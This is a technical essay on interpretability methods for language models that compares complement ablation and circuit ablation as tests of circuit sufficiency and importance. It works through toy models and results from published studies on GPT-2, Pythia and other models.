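The other premise is that removing more edges does not restore performance. The XOR network of Hadad and colleagues, whose output is always x₂, violates it. The component v₁ is essential in the intact network, since the other five cancel out and give 0. But removing v₁, v₂ and v₄ together leaves v₃, v₅ and v₆, which compute x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Their XOR is x₂, so the output is correct again. Of the 32 sets of components that contain v₁, eight can be removed without changing the output, so they have an importance of 0 despite containing an essential component.

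Something similar can happen in language models. For two published circuits in GPT-2 small, Shi and colleagues found that ablating the whole model affected the score less than ablating the circuit alone. This happened when they used values from corrupted prompts, but not when they used zeros. Ablating more edges can therefore undo some of the harm from ablating the circuit.

If ablating more edges never restores performance, a set passes circuit ablation exactly when it shares at least one edge with every circuit that can do the task alone. It need not contain an edge that all those circuits use. If the set shares no edge with one of them, that circuit survives in the complement and the model can still do the task. If it shares an edge with each, the complement contains no working circuit. Hadad and colleagues call a set that stops the task a blocking set, and use the relationship between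 blocking sets and working circuits to find smaller circuits. To pass circuit ablation, a set only has to break every working circuit somewhere, whereas to pass complement ablation it must contain all of at least one.

### What circuit ablation is good for

Researchers learn more from circuit ablation when they remove one part at a time. In the ten-edge chain, removing all ten edges at once cannot distinguish the chain from any of its fragments, but removing them one at a time identifies every edge. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point with a component C that is active only if both A and B are. Disrupting any of the three breaks the output, so disrupting them one at a time finds them all. Restoring clean values one at a time finds only C, because restoring A does not help while B is still corrupted.

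If ablating more edges does not restore performance, results like these imply that every sufficient circuit must contain every essential edge. A circuit that omits one is incomplete, however important the circuit is.

If the importance I is near 0, the complement has passed a sufficiency test, so the model can do the task without the circuit. This refutes a claim that only the circuit can do the task, which ablating the complement could not have done. The result does not show where the alternative mechanism is, since the complement may include 99% of the model's edges. It also does not show that the intact model uses this mechanism, which may become active only after the circuit is ablated.

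Circuit ablation is most directly useful to people who want to get rid of a behaviour, because it measures what happens when they remove a set of parts. They don't need to find the whole mechanism, and a small set that breaks it may be preferable because removing it leaves more of the model intact. For example, *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ablating the 20 top-ranked edges cut retained performance to below 0.1 in all four models it tested. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) ablates selected edges to remove unwanted behaviours, and suggests that dividing attention heads into smaller parts would make the cuts more precise.

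Marks and colleagues used ablation to correct a classifier meant to distinguish professors from nurses. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly, so the classifier could learn either one. A human reviewer looked through the features in its circuit and ablated those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On data with balanced genders, accuracy at predicting profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's answers had matched gender 87.4% of the time, and this fell to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Further training after the ablation raised accuracy on profession to 93.1%, about the same as a classifier trained on balanced data.

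Marks and colleagues measured both what the ablation removed and what it left working. Importance measures only what was removed, because it is the loss on one task. A set of parts that every task depends on will have high importance for each task, and removing it will damage them all.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tested for this problem with six tasks and five models. For each task, it compared the loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit with the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits shared many MLP blocks, so removing the circuit for addition, for example, would also harm unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but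 they varied greatly from prompt to prompt. The neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one prompt.

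## What do model performance and circuit importance say when read together?

Complement ablation shows whether a circuit can do the task by itself, and circuit ablation shows whether everything else can. If each half of the model either works or fails, there are four possible results:

| | Importance (I) near 1 | Importance (I) near 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Retained performance (P) near 1 | Sufficient and important: only the circuit can do the task | Sufficient but dispensable: the circuit and the rest of the model can each do it |
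| Retained performance (P) near 0 | Important but insufficient: neither can do it alone | Neither sufficient nor important: only the rest of the model can do it |

Researchers usually hope to find a circuit that is both sufficient and important. If a circuit is neither, its complement has a P and an I near 1, so they have picked the wrong part of the model.

A sufficient but dispensable circuit may correctly describe one way the model can do the task, but the model has at least one other way. An important but insufficient circuit contains something the task requires but lacks something else it requires. The 20 top-ranked edges in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* are probably an example, because ablating them leaves the model almost unable to do the task, while the circuits that can do the task alone are often large and spread out.

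### A model with four edges

Suppose a model has four edges. Edges p and q bring the same signal to an attention head, s carries the head's output to the end of the model, and u has no effect on the task. The model succeeds at the task if s is live and at least one of p and q is live. It scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so F(M) is 1 and F(∅) is 0.

| Claimed circuit | P | Edges left live by circuit ablation | I |
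|---|---|---|---|
| s, p, q | 1 | u | 1 |
| s, p | 1 | q, u | 1 |
| s | 0 | p, q, u | 1 |
| p | 0 | s, q, u | 0 |
| p, q | 0 | s, u | 1 |
| s, p, q, u | 1 | none | 1 |

The four edges have 16 subsets. Six of them pass complement ablation because they contain s and at least one of p and q. The eight that contain s pass circuit ablation, as do the two that contain both p and q but not s. These ten include all six that pass complement ablation, so researchers who know that a circuit in this model is sufficient can already predict that it will pass circuit ablation.

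The edge s is essential, meaning every circuit that can do the task contains it. The complement of such a circuit lacks s, so it must fail.

The circuit {s, p} gets perfect scores on both tests even though it leaves out q, which can do p's job. Circuit ablation doesn't reveal q because it removes s along with p, and without s the signal from q never reaches the output. Subset completeness would expose the omission, because removing p alone stops the circuit from working but not the full model.

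### Taking away the shared edge

Now suppose that s is gone and that p and q each lead to the output separately, so the task succeeds if either is live. The circuit {p} can do the task, so its P is 1. After circuit ablation, q still does the task, so I is 0. The circuit is therefore sufficient but dispensable. Complement ablation alone cannot show that it is dispensable, because it gives {p} and {p, q} the same perfect score.

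The edges p, q and u have eight subsets. The six that contain at least one of p and q pass complement ablation, but only the two that contain both pass circuit ablation. In this model, every circuit that passes circuit ablation also passes complement ablation, so complement ablation adds nothing once a circuit has passed circuit ablation. Which test is stricter therefore depends on how the model is built, and researchers usually don't know that in advance.

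If adding live edges never harms performance, the model can do without a sufficient circuit only if it has two working circuits with no edge in common. When all working circuits share even one edge, ablating any sufficient circuit harms performance, however many alternatives the model has elsewhere, so high importance is weak evidence against redundancy.

Components can also serve as s. The first MLP block in GPT-2 small is a candidate, since Wang and colleagues found that it was the only MLP block whose removal alone did much harm. If a claimed circuit includes this block, ablating the circuit may stop the model from doing the task, regardless of which attention heads the circuit includes.

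One remedy is to keep the shared component live in every measurement. If s is always live in the four-edge model, F(∅) is still 0, but the circuit {p} now has a P of 1 and an I of 0, which shows that there is another path. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do something similar in their main experiments, where they ablate only attention heads. However, this approach does not test the components that stay live.

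### When contributions are partial

Scores in real models usually fall between 0 and 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* describes three ways two components can jointly affect a later one, and illustrates them with a tiny transformer. Two attention heads, A₁ and A₂, each send a fixed number to a later node. With an AND gate, the node responds only if both heads are live. With an OR gate, it responds fully if either is live. With an ADDER gate, it adds its inputs, 1 from A₁ and 1.5 from A₂.

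If the claimed circuit contains A₁ but not A₂, the scores are:

| Gate | Output with both heads | With A₁ only | With A₂ only | P | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

P and I are equal for the ADDER gate because the contributions simply add up. Since I is 1 minus the retained performance of the complement:

P(C) − I(C) = P(C) + P(complement of C) − 1

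When the contributions of the circuit and its complement are additive, their shares of performance sum to 1 and the difference is 0. A positive difference means the two can do some of the same work. A negative difference means their separate shares sum to less than the full model's performance, so at least some of that performance depends on both.

The difference can be 0 even when contributions don't add up, because these two effects can cancel. Suppose a model's output is the sum of an AND gate and an OR gate with equal weight, and the circuit contains one input to each. With only the circuit intact, the OR gate works and the AND gate fails, so P is 0.5. The same happens with only the complement intact, so I is also 0.5.

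### Which mistakes each test catches

The model with one AND gate and one OR gate also shows how the two tests can complement each other. It comes from the same paper, where A₁ and A₂ feed the AND gate and A₃ and A₄ feed the OR gate. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Claimed circuit | P | I |
|---|---|---|
| All four inputs | 1 | 1 |
| A₂ missing (AND) | 0.5 | 1 |
| A₄ missing (OR) | 1 | 0.5 |

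Complement ablation exposes the missing AND input, and circuit ablation exposes the missing OR input. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* derives a general rule from this. The smallest circuit with the best possible P contains every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one input to each OR gate. For the best possible I, the smallest circuit contains every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one to each AND gate.

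The rule assumes that each gate affects the output directly. The four-edge model breaks this assumption, because p and q form an OR gate whose result must pass through s. This is why the missing q went unnoticed. The errors therefore fall into four groups:

| Error in the claimed circuit | Example | Complement ablation | Circuit ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing serial edge | {p, q}, when the task also needs s | Catches it | Misses it |
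| Missing redundant path, with no essential edge in the circuit | {p}, when p or q is enough | Misses it | Catches it |
| Missing redundant path, with an essential edge in the circuit | {s, p}, when q could replace p | Misses it | Misses it |
| Surplus edge | {s, p, q, u} | Misses it | Misses it |

The way researchers search for a circuit affects which error they are likely to make. A greedy search goes through the edges one at a time and deletes each one if the model can still do the task without it. In the four-edge model, such a search might try p first and delete it. It would then keep q, because the task now depends on q, or the reverse if it tried q first. Either way, the resulting circuit passes both tests but lacks one of the two paths.

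Faster methods estimate each edge's effect while all the other edges are intact. Neither p nor q matters much under those conditions, so such a method may discard both and keep only s, leaving a circuit that is important but insufficient.

Restoring clean values in a corrupted run has the opposite strengths to ablation. If p and q are each enough to produce the answer, restoring either one brings it back, so this method finds both. However, it can miss the inputs to an AND gate.

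*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* combined the two kinds of evidence to find circuits in GPT-2 small for three tasks, and compared them with circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, found by ablation alone. Both sets of circuits generally did about equally well by themselves, but removing the ones found with combined evidence did more damage. An evaluation based only on complement ablation would have missed most of the improvement.

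Detecting surplus edges requires a different check, because adding an irrelevant edge to a circuit changes neither score. Senthil Kumar trained models to concentrate a task in a small circuit, and 19 of the resulting circuits were small enough for him to test every subset of their edges. Eight of them still contained edges he could remove without losing the required accuracy.

### Scores above 1

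A circuit can have a P above 1 if it leaves out components that lower the score for the right answer, such as the two opposing heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose components a and b each add 4 to the score and component n subtracts 4. The whole model scores 4, and the fully ablated model scores 0.

| Claimed circuit | F(C) | P | F(M without C) | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, n | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, b | 8 | 2 | −4 | 2 |
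| a | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, n | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The circuit {a, b} has twice the model's preference for the right answer, so it describes the model poorly, but its score of 2 at least makes the problem visible. The circuit {a} is more misleading because it gets the same perfect scores as the complete circuit. It lacks both b and n, and the two omissions cancel. Ablating the circuit doesn't reveal the omissions, because P and I are always equal when contributions are additive.

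Researchers can seem to have recovered all of a model's performance after finding only half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe as an unsolved problem. One response is to compare the full probability distributions of the circuit and the model, as Conmy and colleagues do. This penalises the circuit for departing from the model in either direction, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

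Opposing components also complicate the MIB benchmark's two scores. A method's CPR score improves when it leaves these components out. The resulting overshoot worsens its CMD score, but finding the components can worsen that score too. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that a method that ranks components by the absolute size of their effect will include strong opposing components early. In the example, adding n to the circuit {a} lowers P from 1 to 0, although n is part of the mechanism.

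The choice between these scores can change which method looks better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 combinations of model and task from MIB. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot. But its average CMD, where 0 is ideal, was about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner.

### The two axes in published work

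Arora and colleagues report both axes for each circuit, aiming for a faithfulness (P) of 1 and a completeness (1 − I) of 0.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B on verb agreement, using four kinds of sentence opening. These ranged from "The parents", which calls for "are", to longer ones such as "The secretaries near the cars", which calls for "have". They ranked the model's internal parts on 300 pairs of prompts, kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit, and measured the circuit on 40 new pairs with mean ablation.

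With the best ranking method, a circuit of about 200 MLP neurons came close to the ideal on both measures. Arora and colleagues counted the same neuron at two token positions as two parts, so the circuit specifies where in the sentence each neuron matters. They also built circuits from the numbers the MLP blocks output instead of the neurons inside the blocks. With an older ranking method, those circuits had to be about 100 times larger.

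The result shows that the 200 neurons can do what the model's neurons contribute to the task and that the remaining neurons cannot, so no entirely separate group of neurons could take over. Like {s, p}, the circuit could still lack neurons that duplicate some of its members but depend on others. It could also contain surplus neurons. Because only MLP neurons were candidates for this circuit, the scores do not show which attention heads the task needs.

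The connections between neurons were much less compact. Arora and colleagues tested circuits made of edges between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, and needed about 100,000 edges to get a faithfulness just above 0.8. A list of 200 neurons is short enough to read, but it leaves out most of the information about how they work together.

A high completeness score can mean opposite things in different papers. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that removing a circuit left accuracy at 0% in 69 of 75 cases and at 0.44% in the other six. It gives those six a completeness of 0.998, but a comparable result would score close to 0 on Arora and colleagues' scale.

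In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring completeness by the complement's accuracy on the task, following two earlier papers on pruning. They meant this measure to replace subset completeness, whose sampled results they considered unreliable.

They also built this measure into DiscoGP, a method for finding circuits. Its training objective favors a small circuit that gives the same answers as the full model and whose complement assigns equal probability to every candidate answer. The method thus searches directly for circuits that are sufficient and important.

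The experiments compared DiscoGP with the greedy search of Conmy and colleagues on GPT-2 small, with ablated values set to zero. The DiscoGP figures are for the version that removes both edges and individual weights.

| Task | Search method | Circuit's accuracy | Complement's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Greedy search | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object | DiscoGP | 100% | 49.2% |
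| Agreement | Greedy search | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Agreement | DiscoGP | 98.0% | 26.0% |

The indirect object task has two candidate names, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Both the greedy circuit and its complement perform at about that level. If the intact model scores 100% and the fully ablated model 50%, the greedy circuit has a P of 0.03 and an I of 0.99. It would look almost as good as the DiscoGP circuit if we judged both only by ablating the circuit. Its low P may partly reflect a change of ablation method, because the greedy search chose its edges using values from corrupted prompts, not zeros.

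The table also shows that raw accuracy is hard to interpret, because chance accuracy depends on the task. A complement that has no information about the task should score 50% when there are two possible answers, but close to 0% when the model has to name a capital city. The agreement prompts offer a choice between forms such as "themselves" and "herself", so the DiscoGP complement's accuracy of 26% is well below chance. It apparently favours the wrong form rather than having no preference. Converting accuracy to I makes this difference clear, because 50% gives an I of 1 and 26% gives about 1.5.

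Vaidyanathan and colleagues use P as their faithfulness score and I as their "kill" score, with the same denominator for both, which puts them on a common scale. They tested several search methods on 15 combinations of model and task, and summarised each measure with their circuit recognition score, which favours small circuits. JuntaLearner, with one standard setting per model, averaged 0.59 for faithfulness and 0.65 for kill, while Matryoshka Attribution averaged 0.58 and 0.55. The two methods were almost equal at finding circuits that could do the task, but removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage.

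They attribute this to the methods training on different ablations. Matryoshka Attribution ablates the complement while it searches, which is how researchers measure P, whereas JuntaLearner ablates the circuit, which is how they measure I.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues add a third measure, "net", which is the circuit's importance for its own task, capped at 1, minus its average importance for other tasks. This helps detect circuits that score well because they contain components many tasks need. On the model Qwen3-1.7B, one older method matched the best kill scores on four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three. For those three tasks, removing the heads it had chosen generally damaged the other tasks more than the one it was supposed to explain.

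## Does the difference show up in real language models?

Three studies ran both tests on trained language models. In each, circuit ablation was the less informative test, because removing very different circuits did about the same damage. A fourth study ran only circuit ablation, but compared the damage with the damage from removing random components and other tasks' circuits.

### Six published circuits

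Shi and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 by testing six circuits from earlier papers. Two are from GPT-2 small. One is the circuit for indirect objects, and the other completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73. Two more are from much smaller models with attention heads but no MLP blocks. The induction circuit continues a sequence that has appeared before, for example by adding "ley" to "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit names the next argument in the documentation of a Python function. The last two are synthetic. A compiler called Tracr turned short programs into transformers, so the researchers knew the right circuits in advance.

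Each circuit faced three strict tests:

- *Equivalence* is complement ablation, scored one prompt at a time. If the circuit matches the model, each should outscore the other on about half of the prompts. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence* is the strict form of circuit ablation, which looks for any statistical relationship between the complement's scores and the model's.
- *Minimality* looks for surplus edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one edge of that path, and record how much the score changes. They repeat this at least a thousand times. An edge of the original circuit counts as surplus if removing it has an effect that does not stand out from these.

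| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

It is doubtful that the docstring circuit passes the minimality test. The paper's main text counts the circuit as minimal, but its appendix reports that fewer than half of the edges had a significant effect.

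No circuit from a trained model passed the equivalence test. The indirect object circuit outscored the model on 24% of prompts, and the other three did so on 3% to 10%. These failures may be less serious than they look, because the test counts how often the circuit scores below the model, regardless of how far below. A circuit that kept 99% of the model's score on every prompt would never outscore the model, so it would fail completely even though its retained performance, P, would be 0.99.

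The independence test is similarly strict, since a circuit fails if its complement carries even a faint trace of the task. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the test misses a real relationship, so the induction circuit's pass is weaker evidence than the other circuits' failures.

The minimality test gave the most concrete result. The researchers removed edges from the two GPT-2 circuits, starting with the least important. They could remove about half of the greater-than circuit and a fifth of the indirect object circuit with little effect on how well the rest matched the model.

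### Random circuits as a yardstick

Tests that nearly every circuit fails cannot show which circuits are better, so Shi and colleagues also used an easier test, which checks whether a circuit does better than random ones. They built each random circuit by walking at random from the input to the output and adding the resulting paths until the circuit reached the chosen size. They drew 100 of these at a time. To pass, the proposed circuit had to be significantly better than 90% of all circuits of that kind, which meant beating at least 96 of the 100.

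For all four circuits from trained models, ablating the proposed circuit did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from its complement. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, this was still true of three circuits but not of the docstring circuit.

Random circuits drawn from the whole model can share essential edges with the proposed circuit. Each one consists of complete paths, so it has a good chance of crossing any bottleneck, particularly in a model as small as the docstring one.

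Shi and colleagues then made the random circuits larger. When they replaced ablated values with zeros, larger random circuits did more damage, as one would expect, until at some size they did as much as the proposed circuit. When they used values from corrupted prompts instead, the proposed circuit kept the same advantage over random circuits of every size. For the two GPT-2 circuits, this held even when the random circuit was the entire model, so their importance, I, was above 1. The researchers concluded from this that a knockout alone cannot establish a circuit's quality.

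Comparison with random circuits worked better as a test of sufficiency. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits containing 30%. In this test, larger random circuits are harder to beat because they are more likely to include the whole mechanism.

If a proposed circuit is the mechanism, a random circuit should do as well only when it happens to contain the proposed one. To test this, the researchers measured how often random circuits of each size did as well as the proposed circuit and how often they contained it. The two rates were closer for the induction circuit than for the docstring circuit, although the two circuits had looked alike when compared only with random circuits.

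### Seventy-five circuits with almost the same score

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026) provides the clearest case of circuit ablation failing to separate circuits. The task is to copy a word. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. The corrupted prompts end with five other random words instead of the repeated ones, so there is no pattern to continue.

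The researchers used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They drew the words from four bands, from rarer to more common, and from a mixture of all four. For each model and each of these five conditions, they ran the greedy search of Conmy and colleagues three times, with fresh words each time. They tested each of the 75 resulting circuits edge by edge on 225 new prompts.

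Ablating the circuit never left a model with more than one correct answer in 225, even though the circuits ranged from about 3% to about 31% of the model's edges and differed in how well they worked alone. In models with at least 160 million parameters, every circuit alone kept at least 80% of the intact model's accuracy. In the smallest model, which often fails at the task even when intact, two of the fifteen circuits kept only 73% to 76%.

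Part of the problem is that accuracy counts only the model's top choice out of tens of thousands of tokens. A complement that ranks the right word second scores zero, the same as one that has no information about the word. Logit difference could have distinguished between them.

Complement ablation also showed a large difference between search methods. The researchers compared the greedy circuits with circuits of the same size from a faster method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each edge carried its corrupted value, then keeps the edges with the largest estimates.

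| Model | Share of edges in the circuit | Accuracy of greedy circuit alone | Accuracy of EAP-IG circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 30.9% | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia 160M | 12.3% | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia 410M | 4.4% | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia 1B | 9.1% | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2.8% | 88% | 2% |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* explains that EAP-IG ranks each edge separately, so the top edges may not connect into working paths. To keep more than half of the intact model's accuracy, EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as the greedy search. If the EAP-IG circuits contained even one essential edge, ablating them would also have brought accuracy to about zero, and the two methods would have looked equally good.

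Complement ablation can also be misleading if researchers leave too much of the model unablated. *Source-level* evaluation, for example, keeps every edge that leaves a component if at least one of them is in the circuit.

The researchers tested only the edges that the search had selected in all five conditions. In the largest model, this shared core had an accuracy of about 12% when tested edge by edge. Source-level evaluation raised its accuracy by 85 percentage points, to about 97%, so an incomplete circuit looked almost perfect. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points. Choosing whole components would also tend to make circuit ablation easier to pass, because the ablation would remove more of the model.

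They repeated both tests with 75 circuits for verb agreement. Each prompt had a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb, like "cabinets" in "The key to the cabinets". The circuits alone kept an average of 90% to 94% of the intact model's accuracy, depending on the model, and the worst circuit kept 81%. Ablating the circuits instead left accuracy no higher than 0.89%.

That last figure, below 1%, is far lower than the 50% that guessing would give, since the model only had to rank "is" above "are" or the reverse. The ablated models ranked the wrong verb higher almost every time. The nearer noun may have caused these errors, or the replacement values may have carried the opposite grammatical number. In either case, circuit ablation did more than remove information about the subject. Once again, it gave almost the same score for every circuit.

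### Twenty edges against thousands

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, published in July 2026, shows that even a small set of edges can pass circuit ablation. The task is to tell whether the next word in a sentence should be a person or a thing. "The bridge was inspected by the" should lead to a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" to a word like "storm". The score is the average logit of more than 400 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things.

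The researchers tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They kept only the sentence pairs for which a model got both versions right, a little under half the total. They ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs and tested the circuits on about 4,000 others.

To measure sufficiency, they restored the circuit's clean values on the corrupted prompt and looked for the smallest circuit that brought back 85% of the difference in score. This is the more permissive of the two ways to test sufficiency, but the circuits still had to be large, with 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. None of the circuits with 300 edges or fewer reached the target.

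To measure importance, they ablated edges from the intact model, starting at the top of the same ranking. Ablating the top twenty removed almost all of the model's preference.

| Model | Edges in the sufficient circuit | P after ablating the top 20 edges | Lowest P after ablating another 20 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1,342 | 0.014 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16,806 | 0.031 | 0.741 |
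| Gemma 3 4B | 4,992 | 0.056 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 12,017 | 0.015 | 0.583 |

The sufficient circuits may be somewhat larger than necessary, because the researchers tried only certain sizes, with wide gaps between the larger ones. But the difference between the two tests is far too large for that to explain. In Llama, the set that reproduces the behaviour is more than 800 times as large as the set whose ablation nearly eliminates it. Someone who ran only circuit ablation could have stopped at 20 edges and reported a very small circuit.

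The last column comes from a stricter control than random edges. The alternatives were all among the 200 highest-ranked edges, so they were likely to matter to some extent. The researchers tried the edges ranked 21 to 40, then 41 to 60, and so on, along with 100 random groups of 20 from ranks 21 to 200. In every model, even the most damaging alternative left more than half of the performance. The effect therefore depends on something particular to the top 20 edges, not just on their high rank.

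Only a few of the 20 edges may be essential. The connection from the input to the first MLP block scored among the highest in the ranking. This block does little to raise the logits of people or things directly; later MLP blocks do most of that. It seems to prepare information about the verb for those later blocks, so cutting it off could disable them all without ablating them directly. Ablating the 20 edges one at a time would show how many are essential. The control cannot show this, because it could produce the same figures if one edge were a bottleneck and the other 19 were unimportant.

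### Does the circuit belong to the task?

Ablating a set may do much more damage than ablating its rivals even if the set has nothing in particular to do with the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, tests for this in two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and in Qwen3 4B. The six tasks are addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

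For each task, the researchers ranked the model's components separately on each of 1,000 prompts. The task's circuit consisted of the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. The researchers then set the circuit's values to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts.

They used two controls. The first is the random set in the study's necessity score, which has as many attention heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. The second is the other tasks' circuits. The *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses without its own circuit, minus the average it loses without each of the other five. These are the averages over all models and tasks, with EAP-IG and with another gradient-based ranking method, relevance patching (RelP):

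| Circuit's components | Ranking method | Necessity | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 |

The first row shows why one control is not enough. Ablating these circuits reduced accuracy more than ablating the random sets did, by an extra 56% of the intact model's accuracy. Ablating another task's circuit would have done almost as much damage, so the comparison with random sets is weaker evidence that these circuits matter than it appears.

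The circuits' contents explain much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists of about 24 of them and no attention heads. On average, that circuit shares about 20 components with the circuit for each of the other tasks. So ablating one circuit is nearly the same experiment as ablating another, and few abilities would survive losing most of a model's MLP blocks.

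The circuit's contents also weaken the first control. The random set comes from outside the circuit, where only about two MLP blocks remain, so it can't match the circuit's 24. In Llama 3.2 3B, the addition circuit included all 28 MLP blocks, leaving none for a random set. The necessity score of 0.56 may therefore include harm that removing any set of that many MLP blocks would cause.

The ranking method also affected which components a circuit contained, more than the task did. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while two EAP-IG circuits for different tasks shared 56%.

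The researchers took pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that were in one task's circuit but not the other's. For most tasks, this harmed the other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more, so excluding the shared components did not generally reveal a task-specific core. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

Circuits made of neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but not exclusive to them. On the colour questions and both sets of science questions, ablating the task's own neurons cost Gemma 2 2B between 55% and 72% of its accuracy. Ablating another task's neurons still removed between 26% and 31%.

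The neuron circuits were weak because few neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. By contrast, the shared circuits of heads and MLP blocks found with EAP-IG typically covered 89% of what mattered on any one prompt. When few components recur, a circuit built from what prompts have in common can miss the most important part. Ablating the neuron circuit for the indirect-object task left accuracy unchanged.

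Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B suggests why. It used features instead of neurons, and ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts again left accuracy at 100%. But when the researchers ablated the top features for each prompt separately, the probability of the right name fell by a factor of more than 160,000. They infer that the recurring features represent the sentence's template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. A specificity gap near zero can therefore mean that ablating a circuit harms every task or that it harms none, so the gap is informative only alongside the size of the damage.

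The study includes no complement ablation. Its results show which tasks the model does worse on when each circuit is ablated, but not whether any circuit can do a task alone.

### Do sufficiency tests need controls too?

Size-matched random circuits are the usual control for sufficiency, but they are too easy to outperform. In the animacy study, random sets with as many edges as the sufficient circuits restored almost none of the score, and in the copying study every circuit outperformed all the random circuits it was compared with. The random circuits of Shi and colleagues provide a more useful comparison because they consist of complete paths and can be much larger than the circuit being tested.

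Specificity matters for sufficiency as well, because a circuit that includes most of a model's general machinery might do many tasks alone. Researchers can check for this by running the circuit on a task it is not supposed to explain. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* includes such a test on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules, depending on the prompt's first token. The model must either copy a token from earlier in the prompt or ignore the prompt's contents and answer from a table memorised during training.

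Before looking for circuits, the researchers checked that the two rules used different parts of the model. In six of the seven models that learned both rules, ablating the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but spared the memorised table. Ablating the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. This is the most convincing kind of evidence that circuit ablation can give, because removing a component that both rules needed would have impaired both.

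Complement ablation gave an equally clear result, with the circuits scoring 99.9% on the rule they came from and 57.7% on the other. The scoring compared only the two rules' answers, so guessing would give about 50%. In the same kind of test on the copying task, circuits from one band of words generally worked well on the others. This difference suggests that the test can distinguish separate mechanisms from different selections of edges for the same mechanism.

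A third control is to change the prompts while keeping the task. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* tested its sufficient circuits on passive sentences from BLiMP, a collection of sentences for testing grammar. Three of the four circuits were still 70% to 95% accurate. Qwen's circuit, which contained the smallest share of its model's edges, was only 33% accurate, compared with 84% for the full model.

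They also replaced the common nouns in the score with names of people and things. With both changes, the full models were still right 84% to 94% of the time, but the circuits' accuracy ranged from 5% in GPT-2 small to 52% in Qwen. Each of these circuits had recovered at least 85% of the score on the original sentences, so they were sufficient for a narrower task than telling people from things.

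## What do the tests miss when a model has redundant parts?

A model is redundant for a task if more than one set of its parts can do it. These sets may work at the same time, or one may do little until another fails. The indirect object circuit contains the best-known case of the second kind.

### The backup heads

In the circuit that Wang and colleagues described in 2022, three attention heads called Name Movers carry out the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend to the earlier names and copy one into the output. The S-Inhibition heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, so they mostly copy "Mary".

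Ablating all three Name Movers should therefore have removed most of the model's preference for "Mary", but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Wang and colleagues searched again for heads that write directly to the output, with the Name Movers ablated, and found that other heads had taken over. They picked the eight with the strongest effect and named them Backup Name Movers.

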